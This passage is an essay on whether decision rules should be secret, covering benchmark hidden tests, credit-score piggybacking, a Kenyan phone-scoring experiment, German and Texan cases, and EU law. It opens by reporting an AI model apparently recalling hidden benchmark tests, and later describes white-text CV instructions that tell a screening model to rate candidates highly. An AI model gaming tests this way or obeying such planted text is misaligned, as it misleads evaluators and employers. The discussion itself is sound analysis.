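The study also tested agents on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks come with hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules it had not been given on 9 of 63 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on one. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. General knowledge of music might be enough to guess some of these. But in an earlier audit that the study cites, Kimi K3.1 kept following a remembered rule after the researchers changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain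 as a guess.

OpenAI's answer is to have experts write new tests privately. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) accepts that private tests prevent leaks but warns that they make results harder for outsiders to verify. OpenAI found the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, because it could read them. If one company had kept those tests private, everyone else would have had to trust its scores.

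### Secret questions and public standards

Exam boards hide their questions but tell candidates what they will be tested on. ETS's *GRE General Test Brochure*, for example, lists verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning, critical thinking and analytical writing. Boards also publish the format, and often a syllabus and a marking scheme. Candidates who use this information to learn more words or practise algebra improve the skills being tested. Memorising 200 live questions raises a candidate's score without improving those skills.

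Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to hold an examiner to account. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reports that when ETS introduced computer testing, it didn't release the tests after scoring, so students couldn't challenge a wrong answer. The association behind the MCAT, the admission test for medical schools, went to court to fight a New York law requiring test companies to disclose used tests, arguing that disclosure would exhaust a finite supply of questions. The association won, and FairTest's director called the ruling "a blow to public accountability", according to Education Week (1990).

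Both sides had a point, and the paper GRE offered a compromise. Its questions had to stay secret only until the exam, and students could later buy booklets of real past tests. The company running an adaptive test can similarly publish each pool of questions after retiring it. This costs money because the company can't reuse those questions, but it limits how long an error can stay hidden.

Keeping test questions secret also hides the standard when a test contains a requirement that nobody has published. The function name in SWE-bench Verified and the vocal ranges in the Bach task were hidden acceptance criteria of this kind. The benchmark designers could have stated both requirements and still kept the tests secret, just as a teacher can tell a class to show its working without revealing the questions.

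Some other decision-makers can also publish their criteria and keep the test items secret. An employer can publish the skills it wants but not its interview questions, and a driving examiner can publish the standard and choose the route on the day. The refund shop can publish its $200 limit and ask a customer an unexpected question about the broken kettle. In all these cases, the decision-maker supplies the test and can replace it if it leaks.

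The questions must also come from a large enough set. One of Gallego's tasks named two possible values for a setting, and GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each. Likewise, if an interviewer has only ten questions, candidates can prepare a good answer to every one.

A lender applies a rule to borrowers' income, debts and payment history, so it usually has no question to hide. If it keeps something secret, it is hiding the standard itself, meaning which features count and by how much. The refund limit is also a standard. The argument for hiding exam questions doesn't justify hiding either standard, so a lender would have to argue instead that secrecy prevents gaming.

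## Gaming in credit scoring, admissions and hiring

A lender may hide its standard to make it harder to game. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) treat secrecy as one move in a longer contest between the people who design decision rules and the people who face them. A lender that wants to tell borrowers apart has to use proxies for creditworthiness, which borrowers can manipulate. The only alternative is to treat everyone in a group alike, as the United States does when it selects diversity visa winners by lottery, which leaves no proxy to game.

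Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming tactics into avoidance, alteration and obfuscation. For example, a borrower might keep a debt off the lender's records, pay down a credit card just before applying, or make dozens of pointless calls so that an app monitoring the phone collects little useful data. The model's designer can respond by disclosing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it quickly, or switching to features that people find hard to change.

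*The Algorithm Game* says that gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but that it usually makes decisions less accurate, takes up both sides' time and money, and benefits only those who are willing and able to do it. The paper doesn't rank these concerns. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a draft article, calls *The Algorithm Game* one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming, but objects that it doesn't examine in depth when disclosure leads to gaming. Evidence from credit, welfare and school admissions helps answer that question.

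### Renting a stranger's credit history

For years, people could raise their FICO score, the main US credit score, through accounts that belonged to someone else. FICO (then called Fair Isaac) keeps its formula secret, but its treatment of these accounts followed from a public regulation.

An authorised user is someone who may use another person's credit card account without being liable for the debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by Federal Reserve economists, explains why these accounts came to affect users' credit scores. In the 1970s, women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported accounts they shared with their husbands in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, a federal regulation has required lenders to report such accounts for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider them when that spouse applies for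 credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which ones were spouses. Scoring companies therefore couldn't distinguish spouses from other authorised users, and all of them benefited from the account's whole history, including the years before they joined it.

In 2007, companies began selling this benefit, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, which the company shares with a cardholder who has a good record and agrees to add the customer to an old account. The customer never gets the card or its number. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the customer's score may rise without any change in their ability to repay.

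Avery and colleagues estimated how much a customer's credit score could rise if they became an authorised user on someone else's account. They used the credit records of 232,467 people from June 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to mimic the industry's models. Its scores are percentiles, so a score of 40 means about 40% of people score the same or lower. They added an imaginary authorised-user account to each record. The account had been opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no missed payments. The average score rose by 6.9 points.

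People with little history gained far more. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old went from an average of 37.9 to 60.3, and those with two or fewer accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. About half of the people with so few accounts who started in subprime, the riskiest category, moved into a better one. A bad history was much harder to hide, and only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies moved up to the next category.

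These figures are close to the most a customer could gain, since the imaginary account was older and had a higher limit than about 90% of real ones. They also give reason to doubt that all piggybackers are bad risks. The people who gained most had short credit histories, which give a lender little evidence either way, so some of them would have repaid anyway. For them, a rented account could lead a lender to approve an application it would otherwise have wrongly refused.

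Avery and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which the rating agency Fitch pointed to authorised-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. This alone proves little, because over a third of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had at least one such account. To show that the accounts misled lenders, Fitch would have had to compare borrowers who had them with borrowers who had similar scores but no such accounts.

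### How the scorers responded

FICO first tried to remove the proxy by deciding, in 2007, to leave authorised users out of its next score, FICO 08. Several banks then told FICO that they relied on its score to meet the legal duty to consider a spouse's credit, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. FICO reversed its decision in July 2008. Its *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* (2008) announced a way to count these accounts while limiting the effect of tampering, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. *Piggybacking to Boost FICO Scores*, an article on the consumer site Credit.com, notes that FICO kept secret its method for telling legitimate authorised users from the rest.

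Removing authorised-user accounts would have reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them and tested its predictions of repayment on new loans, a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. Accuracy fell more for people with few accounts or short histories, and the scores of authorised users in these groups dropped by an average of four to five points. The records date from before companies began selling piggybacking, so nearly all the authorised-user accounts in them were probably genuine. If many had been rented, they would have been even less useful for predicting repayment. The law on spouses was therefore the main obstacle to removing a proxy that people could buy.

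FICO's secret filter didn't end the piggybacking trade. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against BoostMyScore, which promised that credit scores would rise by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. The company charged between $325 and $4,000, according to FoolProof's *"Piggybacking" Credit Repair Company Deceived Consumers*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) puts its revenue at more than $6.6 million since 2015. At those prices, the company must have made at least 1,650 sales and perhaps as many as 20,000.

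In December 2019, another credit-repair business paid $152,500 for BoostMyScore's list of 220 cardholders willing to rent out 524 accounts, or about $290 an account, according to an FTC complaint that Rhode quotes in *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*. Colorado's attorney general reached a settlement with another seller in December 2024, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Colorado credit repair company shut down for deceptive 'piggybacking' scheme*.

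These sales show demand for piggybacking but don't show whether it worked. The FTC's complaint against BoostMyScore indicated that most mortgage underwriters disregard piggybacked accounts. In another case, a FICO scientist helped the FTC refute a company's claim that piggybacking would always lift scores into the 700s. Customers couldn't check such claims before paying because they didn't know how FICO's filter worked. Secrecy may have protected lenders, but it also helped sellers charge for guesses about the formula.

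The customers with the most to gain from buying authorised-user status had short credit histories, but the upfront fee of hundreds or thousands of dollars kept some people out. A parent with an old, well-managed card can give a child much the same benefit for free. In the Federal Reserve's sample, only 19.9% of black people had an authorised-user account, compared with over a third of the whole sample. In a later settlement, the FTC distinguished paid arrangements from family ones by whether the new user has actual access to the account.

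### A Kenyan experiment with the rule hidden and disclosed

Piggybacking can't show how accurate FICO's score would be if the company published its formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) compared accuracy with and without disclosure of the formula in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

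Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as how many calls people made and which apps they used.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants got the same reward whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The online appendix lists other offers, including 3 shillings for each evening text and a deduction of 3 shillings for each call received during working hours.

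In their model, a person who earns β cents for each unit of a behaviour changes it from its natural level x to

x + β/c,

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. At a cent per action, the average participant would therefore send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. They would receive about one extra call, since that depends on somebody else.

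People also differed in how readily they changed their behaviour. In the model, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability responds about twice as strongly as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology found changing their behaviour about 9% easier than others did.

This variation does more damage than the average response does. If a published rule led everyone to send exactly 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 29. But if some people send 20 extra and others 40, the number of texts partly measures how good people are at gaming, and the researchers can't tell from the total how many texts a person would have sent anyway.

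### Two rules for guessing income

The researchers then wrote rules to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. The standard version used LASSO, a common method that picks a few features and gives each a weight. It fits the weights to people's natural behaviour and assumes that this behaviour won't change. The manipulation-resistant version allowed for the expected response by choosing the base payment α and the weights β that minimise the average of

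[y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the payment a person should get and C contains the cost of changing each behaviour. If texts are easy to change, a large weight on texts also brings in a lot of noise, so the method reduces the weight.

The standard rule for income paid more to people who made many calls and received many texts, and less to people who sent many texts. The resistant rule cut the deduction for each text sent from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents. It also replaced received texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

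In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain language and could use sliders to work out what they would earn. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the payments across all targets.

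| Type of rule | Hidden | Disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues estimate the cost of disclosing the resistant rule at 9.3%, with a margin of error running from about 1% to 18%. They compare it with keeping the standard rule secret, which is what a lender would normally be giving up. A 2020 version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the cost at about 8%.

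Secrecy prevented gaming in this experiment. When the formula was hidden, the standard rule's error was close to the $3.66 the researchers expected if nobody changed their behaviour. Participants who knew only the target often guessed badly. Across all the targets, they moved in the direction the rule rewarded in 38.5% of the researchers' estimates, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the formula. Most of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the difference makes sense, since someone who assumed that rich people send a lot of texts would have lost money.

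The resistant rule recovered more than half of the accuracy that the standard rule lost when it was disclosed. The evidence for this is fairly strong across all the targets together (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference between the disclosed rules could be due to chance. Neither income rule was much use, because phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. Paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate.

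### Secrets that last a week

The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted less than a week, at most $10 was at stake, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced the hidden version. A lender, by contrast, may use the same rule for months, and its borrowers may come back repeatedly and talk to one another.

Björkegren and colleagues relay a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who got around a real lender's secret rule. Over several months, he used 30 SIM cards to generate data and study which loans the lender approved. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The SIM cards let him make many attempts with inputs he chose, as Lowd and Meek assume an attacker can. An honest borrower with one phone could not practically have done the same.

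Ordinary borrowers act on partial knowledge instead. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, getting larger digital loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in their mobile accounts. This could be honest improvement, since continued saving may make them better able to repay, but someone who deposits money before applying and withdraws it afterwards is gaming.

Asking a question can reveal a criterion. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites an experiment in Indonesia where officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. On a follow-up survey, people understated their ownership by 16% to look poorer. They could guess why a government might want to know, even without seeing a formula. Anyone could easily lie about owning a television, at least until someone came to check.

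People can still game a rule that is disclosed only to insiders. In Colombia, the government gave the formula for welfare eligibility to local officials but not to the public. Manipulation then reached an amount equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to research that Björkegren and colleagues cite. People reportedly hid their assets, and families reportedly even borrowed and lent children. The secrecy also left families without a helpful official knowing less about the formula than their neighbours did.

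### Reconstructing Germany's credit score

People can also investigate a secret rule to challenge it. In early 2018, the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched OpenSCHUFA to find out how SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit rating agency, calculates its score. They helped people request their own data from SCHUFA and asked them to donate the reports they received. By November 2018, people had made more than 30,000 requests through the project and donated more than 3,000 reports, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018).

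Journalists from Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of these reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. *MA Social bias in scoring*, the project page for a master's thesis that used the same reports, notes that they were unstructured and that the journalists spent a great deal of time converting them.

The journalists found that older people, women and people who rarely moved house tended to score better, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They also learned that SCHUFA had used four versions of its scoring method since 1997. These findings don't reveal the formula. Older people may score better because SCHUFA counts age, or because it counts something that usually comes with age, such as having had a bank account for a long time.

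The learning-theory results help explain why the 2,000 donated reports didn't reveal more about the scoring. Tramèr and colleagues could copy simple models quickly because they saw the scores, knew which features went in and chose their own inputs. Donors could not change only their age, keeping the same bank account and address, to test its effect on their score.

A sample of this size is good for detecting broad patterns but not rare conditions. With 2,000 reports split into two equal groups, researchers can detect an average difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. But a clause that affects one person in 1,000 would apply to about two of the donors, too few for anyone to recognise it as a rule. The donors were also volunteers, and people who were worried about their scores may have been more eager to take part.

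The findings were of very little use to potential cheats. Nobody can change their age to get a phone contract, and delaying a move for the sake of a credit score would be expensive. But the findings let the public ask whether a credit score should favour women over men, or penalise people who move for work. Bambauer and Zarsky note that features that are hard to change protect a lender from gaming. They also make a low score hard to improve. Because such features are already hard to game, preventing gaming is a weaker reason to keep them secret.

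### Choosing a school under the Texas rule

Under a fully public rule that began in 1998, Texas guaranteed students who graduated in the top 10% of their high school class a place at any of its public universities, including the most selective. The policy was meant to widen access for disadvantaged and minority students. It had to be public because a guarantee can encourage such students only if they know about it.

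A student can also reach the top 10% by choosing weaker classmates. Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) concluded in *Jockeying for Position* that as many as 25% of students with both a motive and an opportunity enrolled in a different high school to improve their chances. These students tended to pick the neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school, a public school that admits students from a wider area.

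The 25% is an upper figure for a small group. UCLA Faculty Association's *The Affirmative Action Controversy* (2011) points out that the overall effect was small, partly because few students had a choice of schools. Changing schools raises a student's rank without adding to their knowledge. It also carries a risk that buying a credit history doesn't, since a student who gives up a magnet school may get a worse education.

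Such moves also take places from other students. Suppose a school has 400 students in a year, so the top 10%, or 40, qualify. If ten strong students arrive from elsewhere and all finish near the top, 41 of the 410 qualify, but only 31 of them are from the original 400, so nine students lose a guarantee they would have had.

Cullen and colleagues found that the students displaced from the top 10% were typically from minorities, whatever the race of those who displaced them. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted in The Unbroken Window's *Unintended Consequences Episode 10598344* (2011), minority students had more opportunities to switch schools and were more likely to do so. Even so, the net effect of switching was a slight fall in the minority share of the top 10%.

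Texas couldn't correct for school switching by requiring a higher class rank, the way the school in Hardt and colleagues' example requires more books, because a student's rank would still depend on their classmates. The state could instead rank students against those from the same middle school. This would make switching at 14 pointless, though some families might then switch earlier. Overall, publishing the rule seems to have done modest damage, mainly because the proxy was awkward to change.

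### How these cases compare with the models

In models of strategic applicants, an owner who allows for gaming can publish a rule and lose little. The Kenyan experiment partly supports this. The resistant rule beat the standard one after disclosure, but it didn't eliminate the loss, whereas the best rule in the simplest examples does. Those examples assume that everyone can raise their score by the same maximum amount. In Kenya, that amount differed between people, and the researchers knew only roughly by how much.

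In the experiment, both rules performed better when hidden, contrary to the prediction that hiding a well-prepared rule makes it less accurate. What Ghalme and colleagues call the price of opacity was about −86 cents for the standard rule and −42 cents for the resistant one. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it guarantees a positive price only if the published rule makes few mistakes, and phone use predicted the targets only weakly.

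The form of the payment probably mattered too. In the models, an applicant who stops just short of the threshold gets nothing. The Kenyan app used graduated payments, so someone who made three calls too few under the resistant income rule lost less than two cents. Most lenders either approve or refuse a loan, so a creditworthy borrower who guesses the threshold slightly too low could lose the whole loan, as happened to many of the simulated applicants in the Prosper loan data. The Kenyan figures may therefore understate how much secrecy harms a real lender's creditworthy customers.

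Björkegren and colleagues also tested the common practice of keeping a rule secret and retraining it as people adapt. In a simulation chosen to show how badly this can go, a standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 on its training data to about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining lowered the error to about 1,500, and the next retraining raised it to 4,200 again. The rule alternated between relying on the most easily gamed feature and giving it almost no weight. The resistant rule's error was about 7. Retraining did much better in a simulation with the Kenyan data, where it nearly matched the resistant rule after about four rounds and then began to get worse. Shao and colleagues also found that an owner learns less from people who are still responding to an old rule.

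The simpler models leave out how unequally people learn and respond. The fraudster had 30 SIM cards, some BoostMyScore customers had $4,000, and some Texan families lived near a second school. Secrecy removes the advantage of being able to act on a known formula, but it gives an advantage to people who can afford to investigate or buy advice.

### Hiring and text that a model reads

Bambauer and Zarsky use employability scores as one of their main examples. The Kenyan results suggest that a program that screens CVs would be weakest where it relies on wording, which is as easy to change as text messages. A job advertisement already discloses much of the rule, so an applicant can copy its terms into a CV without gaining any of the skills. An employer could measure the problem as the Kenyan researchers did, by paying people to raise their scores and recording which features changed. Verified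 qualifications would probably change less than lists of skills.

If a language model screens CVs, an applicant can add an instruction to rate the candidate highly, written in white text that a person won't notice. The model might follow it. A researcher could try the same trick on an AI that reviews papers. Keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent this, because the trick doesn't depend on knowing what the employer or journal values. It would be more useful to give the model only the text that a human reader would see, and to test it with pairs of documents that differ only in the hidden line.

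Submitting two versions of the same CV can reveal criteria that nobody chose. Suppose a language model that screens CVs gives higher scores to prose written by another language model. Applicants who had a chatbot polish their CVs would benefit without knowing why, and the employer couldn't disclose the preference because it wouldn't know about it either. Submitting each CV in the applicant's own words, and again after a chatbot has rewritten it with the same facts, would show how much the wording affects the score.

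## Is gaming a good reason for secrecy? The legal and policy argument

Police forces, tax authorities, lenders and insurers often defend secret rules by warning that people would "game the system" if they knew how it worked. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collect examples of this defence and find that the people who use it rarely explain the benefits and drawbacks. In one example, a spokesperson for the Baltimore County police refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using a phone-tracking device, because the answer might reveal how officers used it.

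The defence depends on four premises:

1. People who know a rule can change the proxies it relies on.
2. The changed proxies no longer reflect the quality that matters.
3. The resulting mistakes cost more than disclosure is worth.
4. Secrecy prevents people from making these changes.

If any of these is false, gaming doesn't justify keeping the rule secret.

### What people can change

Under the test Cofone and Strandburg propose, disclosure is dangerous only if the proxies loosely match what would ideally decide the case, people can easily alter them, and the alterations lead to wrong decisions. The alterations must also be worth the effort, which may be great if someone has to change many features at once.

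One of their examples is a program that helps a parole board decide whom to release. The board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but it has too little data to predict that well, so the program predicts rearrest instead. It uses features from official records, such as past arrests, employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison.

Prisoners can't change the board's decision to predict rearrest, and they probably can't alter the records. They can change only some of the features the program uses. For example, they can behave better but can't undo an arrest. The board could therefore announce that it predicts rearrest without helping anyone game the program. Critics could then object that many arrests aren't for violent crimes, and that police arrest some groups more readily than others.

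Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosing an obvious feature changes little, since any borrower can guess that income matters. They see no gaming of the mortgage-risk criteria that Canadian banks disclose, because income, employment and savings are hard to fake.

They also expect complicated rules to be hard to game, because people would have to understand how dozens of features combine. This is less convincing, because Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer got messages past a filter by trial and error, without understanding it. Records kept by third parties aren't always a barrier either. Piggybacking customers paid to have a stranger's genuine account added to their credit bureau file, without hacking the bureau.

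Refund chatbots are easier to game than the parole program in one respect, because the customer writes most of the chatbot's input, while the parole program uses official records. A customer can easily change a claim from $210 to $190 or add a sad story. A shop can reduce this risk by checking the claim against its own order records.

### When the change isn't a mistake

Some people who respond to a rule come to deserve a better result, like the borrower who stops missing payments.

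People can also get the right decision by misleading a program that uses a bad rule. Suppose the parole board's policy is to release anyone who is unlikely to be violent, but the program predicts rearrest for any crime. A prisoner with a drug addiction may be likely to be rearrested for possession but not for violence. If the prisoner hides the addiction, the program wrongly predicts no rearrest, and the board makes the release decision its policy calls for. Cofone and Strandburg give a similar example of job applicants who change their names to avoid a program's racial bias.

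In *The right to game AI-systems*, the legal researcher van den Boom goes further and proposes treating gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare. Some car insurers, for example, set premiums using a device that monitors driving. A driver who asks why the premium has gone up may hear only that "driving style" or "route choices" played a part. Van den Boom argues that people in this position should be free to find out how the system works and adjust their behaviour. The proposal is deliberately speculative and excludes malicious exploitation.

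Much of this isn't gaming in the strict sense. A driver who learns that hard braking counts and brakes more gently is probably a safer driver. The difficult case is someone who drives carefully only while the device is on. That person pays too little, and other customers may have to make up the difference.

The argument for a right to game is stronger for people who have no other remedy. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. According to van den Boom, the people it flagged couldn't find out why, so they couldn't challenge the government's suspicion. An explanation and a chance to appeal would have helped them more than a right to game, because gaming works only for people who guess the rule correctly and leaves the rule in place for everyone else.

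### What secrecy protects

Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that gaming an automated rule can do more damage than fooling one official. A single program may replace thousands of human decision-makers, so one trick works everywhere. An interviewer may also notice that every candidate now wears a suit and stop giving credit for it, while a program keeps giving credit until someone changes it.

But an owner can often use a better proxy instead of hiding a bad one. In another of their examples, a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Anyone could game that by buying a subscription. If the company uses grades in software engineering courses instead, it can publish the criterion, because the easiest way to get good grades is usually to learn the subject. The company could catch anyone who lied by checking their university transcript.

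The gaming defence therefore tends to be most plausible for the weakest rules, which are also the ones people have most reason to challenge. By Ghalme and colleagues' theorem, hiding a rule can gain little if the rule makes few mistakes when published, and the Kenyan rules that did better when hidden were already weak predictors.

Secrecy also has to keep the rule from people who would abuse it. It does this poorly when they can easily try again, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards could. The rule stays secret longer if each attempt takes money or effort, or if each person gets only one attempt.

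### Fraud detection, tax audits and trade secrets

Defenders of secrecy have a good case in fraud detection. Someone with a stolen card will try to pick an amount that the bank doesn't check. The amount is weak evidence of whether a payment is honest, the thief can easily change it, and every fraudulent payment that gets through is a mistake. Probing is also risky, since a suspicious payment may lead the bank to block the card. Banks therefore hide their methods and, according to research that Cofone and Strandburg cite, often change them.

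Preventing gaming doesn't require hiding everything. In 2014, researchers reported that the discussion site Reddit published all its code except the "vote fuzzing" part, which it kept secret to stop automated accounts from manipulating votes.

Tax authorities make a similar argument. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives tax returns a score, known as DIF, to help decide which ones to audit. It keeps the formula and the scores secret, even from the taxpayers concerned. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". In *Huene v. US Department of the Treasury* (2012), a recommendation to a federal court in California accepted that releasing DIF scores could help taxpayers lower them and avoid an audit.

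An individual taxpayer could learn very little from one score a year, but a tax-preparation firm could compare the scores of thousands of clients. If the score were a weighted sum of 50 entries on the return plus a constant, the firm could calculate the formula from 51 suitable returns with exact scores, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in their attack on scoring services. The concern in *Huene* is therefore more reasonable than it first appears.

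The risk of gaming doesn't mean the IRS has to hide how often it audits different groups or how often those audits find unpaid tax. The agency can also audit some returns at random.

Trade secrecy is a separate argument because it concerns competitors rather than applicants. When Consumers Union tried to obtain the scoring models of AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality was in the public interest. A company that has spent years building a model has a real interest in stopping rivals from copying it. But telling a customer that a recent accident raised the premium doesn't give rivals the model, and a judge or auditor can inspect the model privately. A $200 refund limit took no costly research to set, so hiding it seems to protect no investment.

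### Whose interests the owner serves

The owner of a rule usually decides whether to keep it secret. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal who can't easily check the agent's work. Cofone and Strandburg treat public officials and, less directly, private companies that make important decisions about jobs, housing or credit as agents of the public.

These agents have interests of their own. An elected judge may detain too many defendants before trial, because a crime by someone the judge released makes the news and a needless detention doesn't. Owners can also use secrecy to hide bias or a lack of effort. They therefore have reason to exaggerate the threat of gaming, even when part of it is real.

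An outsider can test the owner's account by looking at the rule's mistakes. Suppose the shop's staff carefully recheck 1,000 refund claims that the chatbot decided, and conclude that 800 were genuine and 200 false. The chatbot had refused 90 of the genuine claims and paid 10 of the false ones. This breakdown, called an error profile, is more informative than the overall error rate of 10%.

Most of these mistakes favour the shop. It saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, and many customers give up without complaining, so it has little incentive to look for these errors. An imbalance isn't proof of wrongdoing, since criminal courts also accept that some guilty people will go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. But the shop should be able to explain why its own imbalance is reasonable.

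An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 900 of the same 1,000 customers wrote in English and 100 in another language. If the chatbot got 63 of the English speakers' cases wrong and 37 of the others', the error rates would be 7% and 37%, but the overall rate would still be 10%.

None of these figures would help anyone game a rule, because they don't reveal which features to change. Gaming is therefore no reason to withhold them. A legislator could require owners to publish these figures for any rule that seriously affects people. The law could also create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure when there is a large gap between groups, so that the owner would have to reveal more unless it could justify the gap.

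Disclosure could happen in stages. The shop would first publish its error rates. If they looked bad, it would have to explain which data the chatbot uses and what the shop designed it to do. If that explanation was inadequate, an auditor would inspect the full rule, and the shop might have to publish parts of it.

Disclosure can also vary by audience. A refused customer needs the reasons for one decision, while an auditor may need the exact threshold. A court can let the opposing side's lawyers and experts see a trade secret under an order that forbids them from sharing it. These intermediaries can have conflicts of interest, especially an auditor chosen and paid by the company.

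Error rates can be hard to obtain. A lender doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it approves a few of them at random. Some hidden rules have no error rate. WhatsApp's instruction to its support chatbot not to recommend a regulator didn't accept or refuse anyone, so a table of right and wrong decisions wouldn't have revealed it.

### What the law requires

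US credit law already requires lenders to disclose part of their criteria to applicants they refuse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles these applicants to specific reasons, and its implementing regulation has long barred lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders must give the main reasons, but they don't have to explain how or why each factor counted. For instance, a notice can say "length of residence" without stating how many years would have been enough.

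Borrowers can learn from these notices which feature to improve or challenge, and can correct the record if it is wrong, without seeing the formula. Cofone and Strandburg observe that banks and credit bureaus disclose the features they use but not the exact weights. They add that the law doesn't require employers or landlords to disclose their criteria, though it does forbid them to rely on characteristics such as race.

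In the European Union, the main protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. But a recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, adds that access shouldn't adversely affect trade secrets. Van den Boom argues that companies often use this exception to avoid giving any useful explanation.

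Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the position of people who want an explanation. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. If only the lender's decision counted under Article 22, she might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

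*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

That kind of explanation resembles a successful probe. A customer who is told that paying off €300 of debt would have changed the decision learns something that Lowd and Meek's attacker would need several requests to find. An honest applicant gets this information without applying repeatedly.

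The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. Only a limited audience sees the information, but the company can't decide alone whether to withhold it. The process is slow, and few people will go to court over a phone contract. A refused $210 refund may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

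The most specific provision on system prompts is Measure 7.1 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the measure commits signatories to describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate. The report must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different instructions, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt.

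The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the measure informs a regulator, not users. The measure applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, so the refund shop, which writes its own prompt for somebody else's model, has no such duty under the code.

### Should companies publish system prompts?

The case for publishing prompts in full starts from how easily a company can change them. *Make The Prompt Public*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that training a model to hold a particular view takes weeks or months, while anyone with access can add a line to the prompt in minutes. An unauthorised change of this kind made Grok talk about South Africa. If the prompt is public, outsiders can spot such a line and criticise it.

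The forecasters also worry about less obvious manipulation. A chatbot could steer people towards its owner's opinions, or recommend an advertiser's drug to someone who is sad. A company that planned this carefully could train the model to do it without mentioning it in the prompt. The group therefore wants companies to publish model specifications too, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec.

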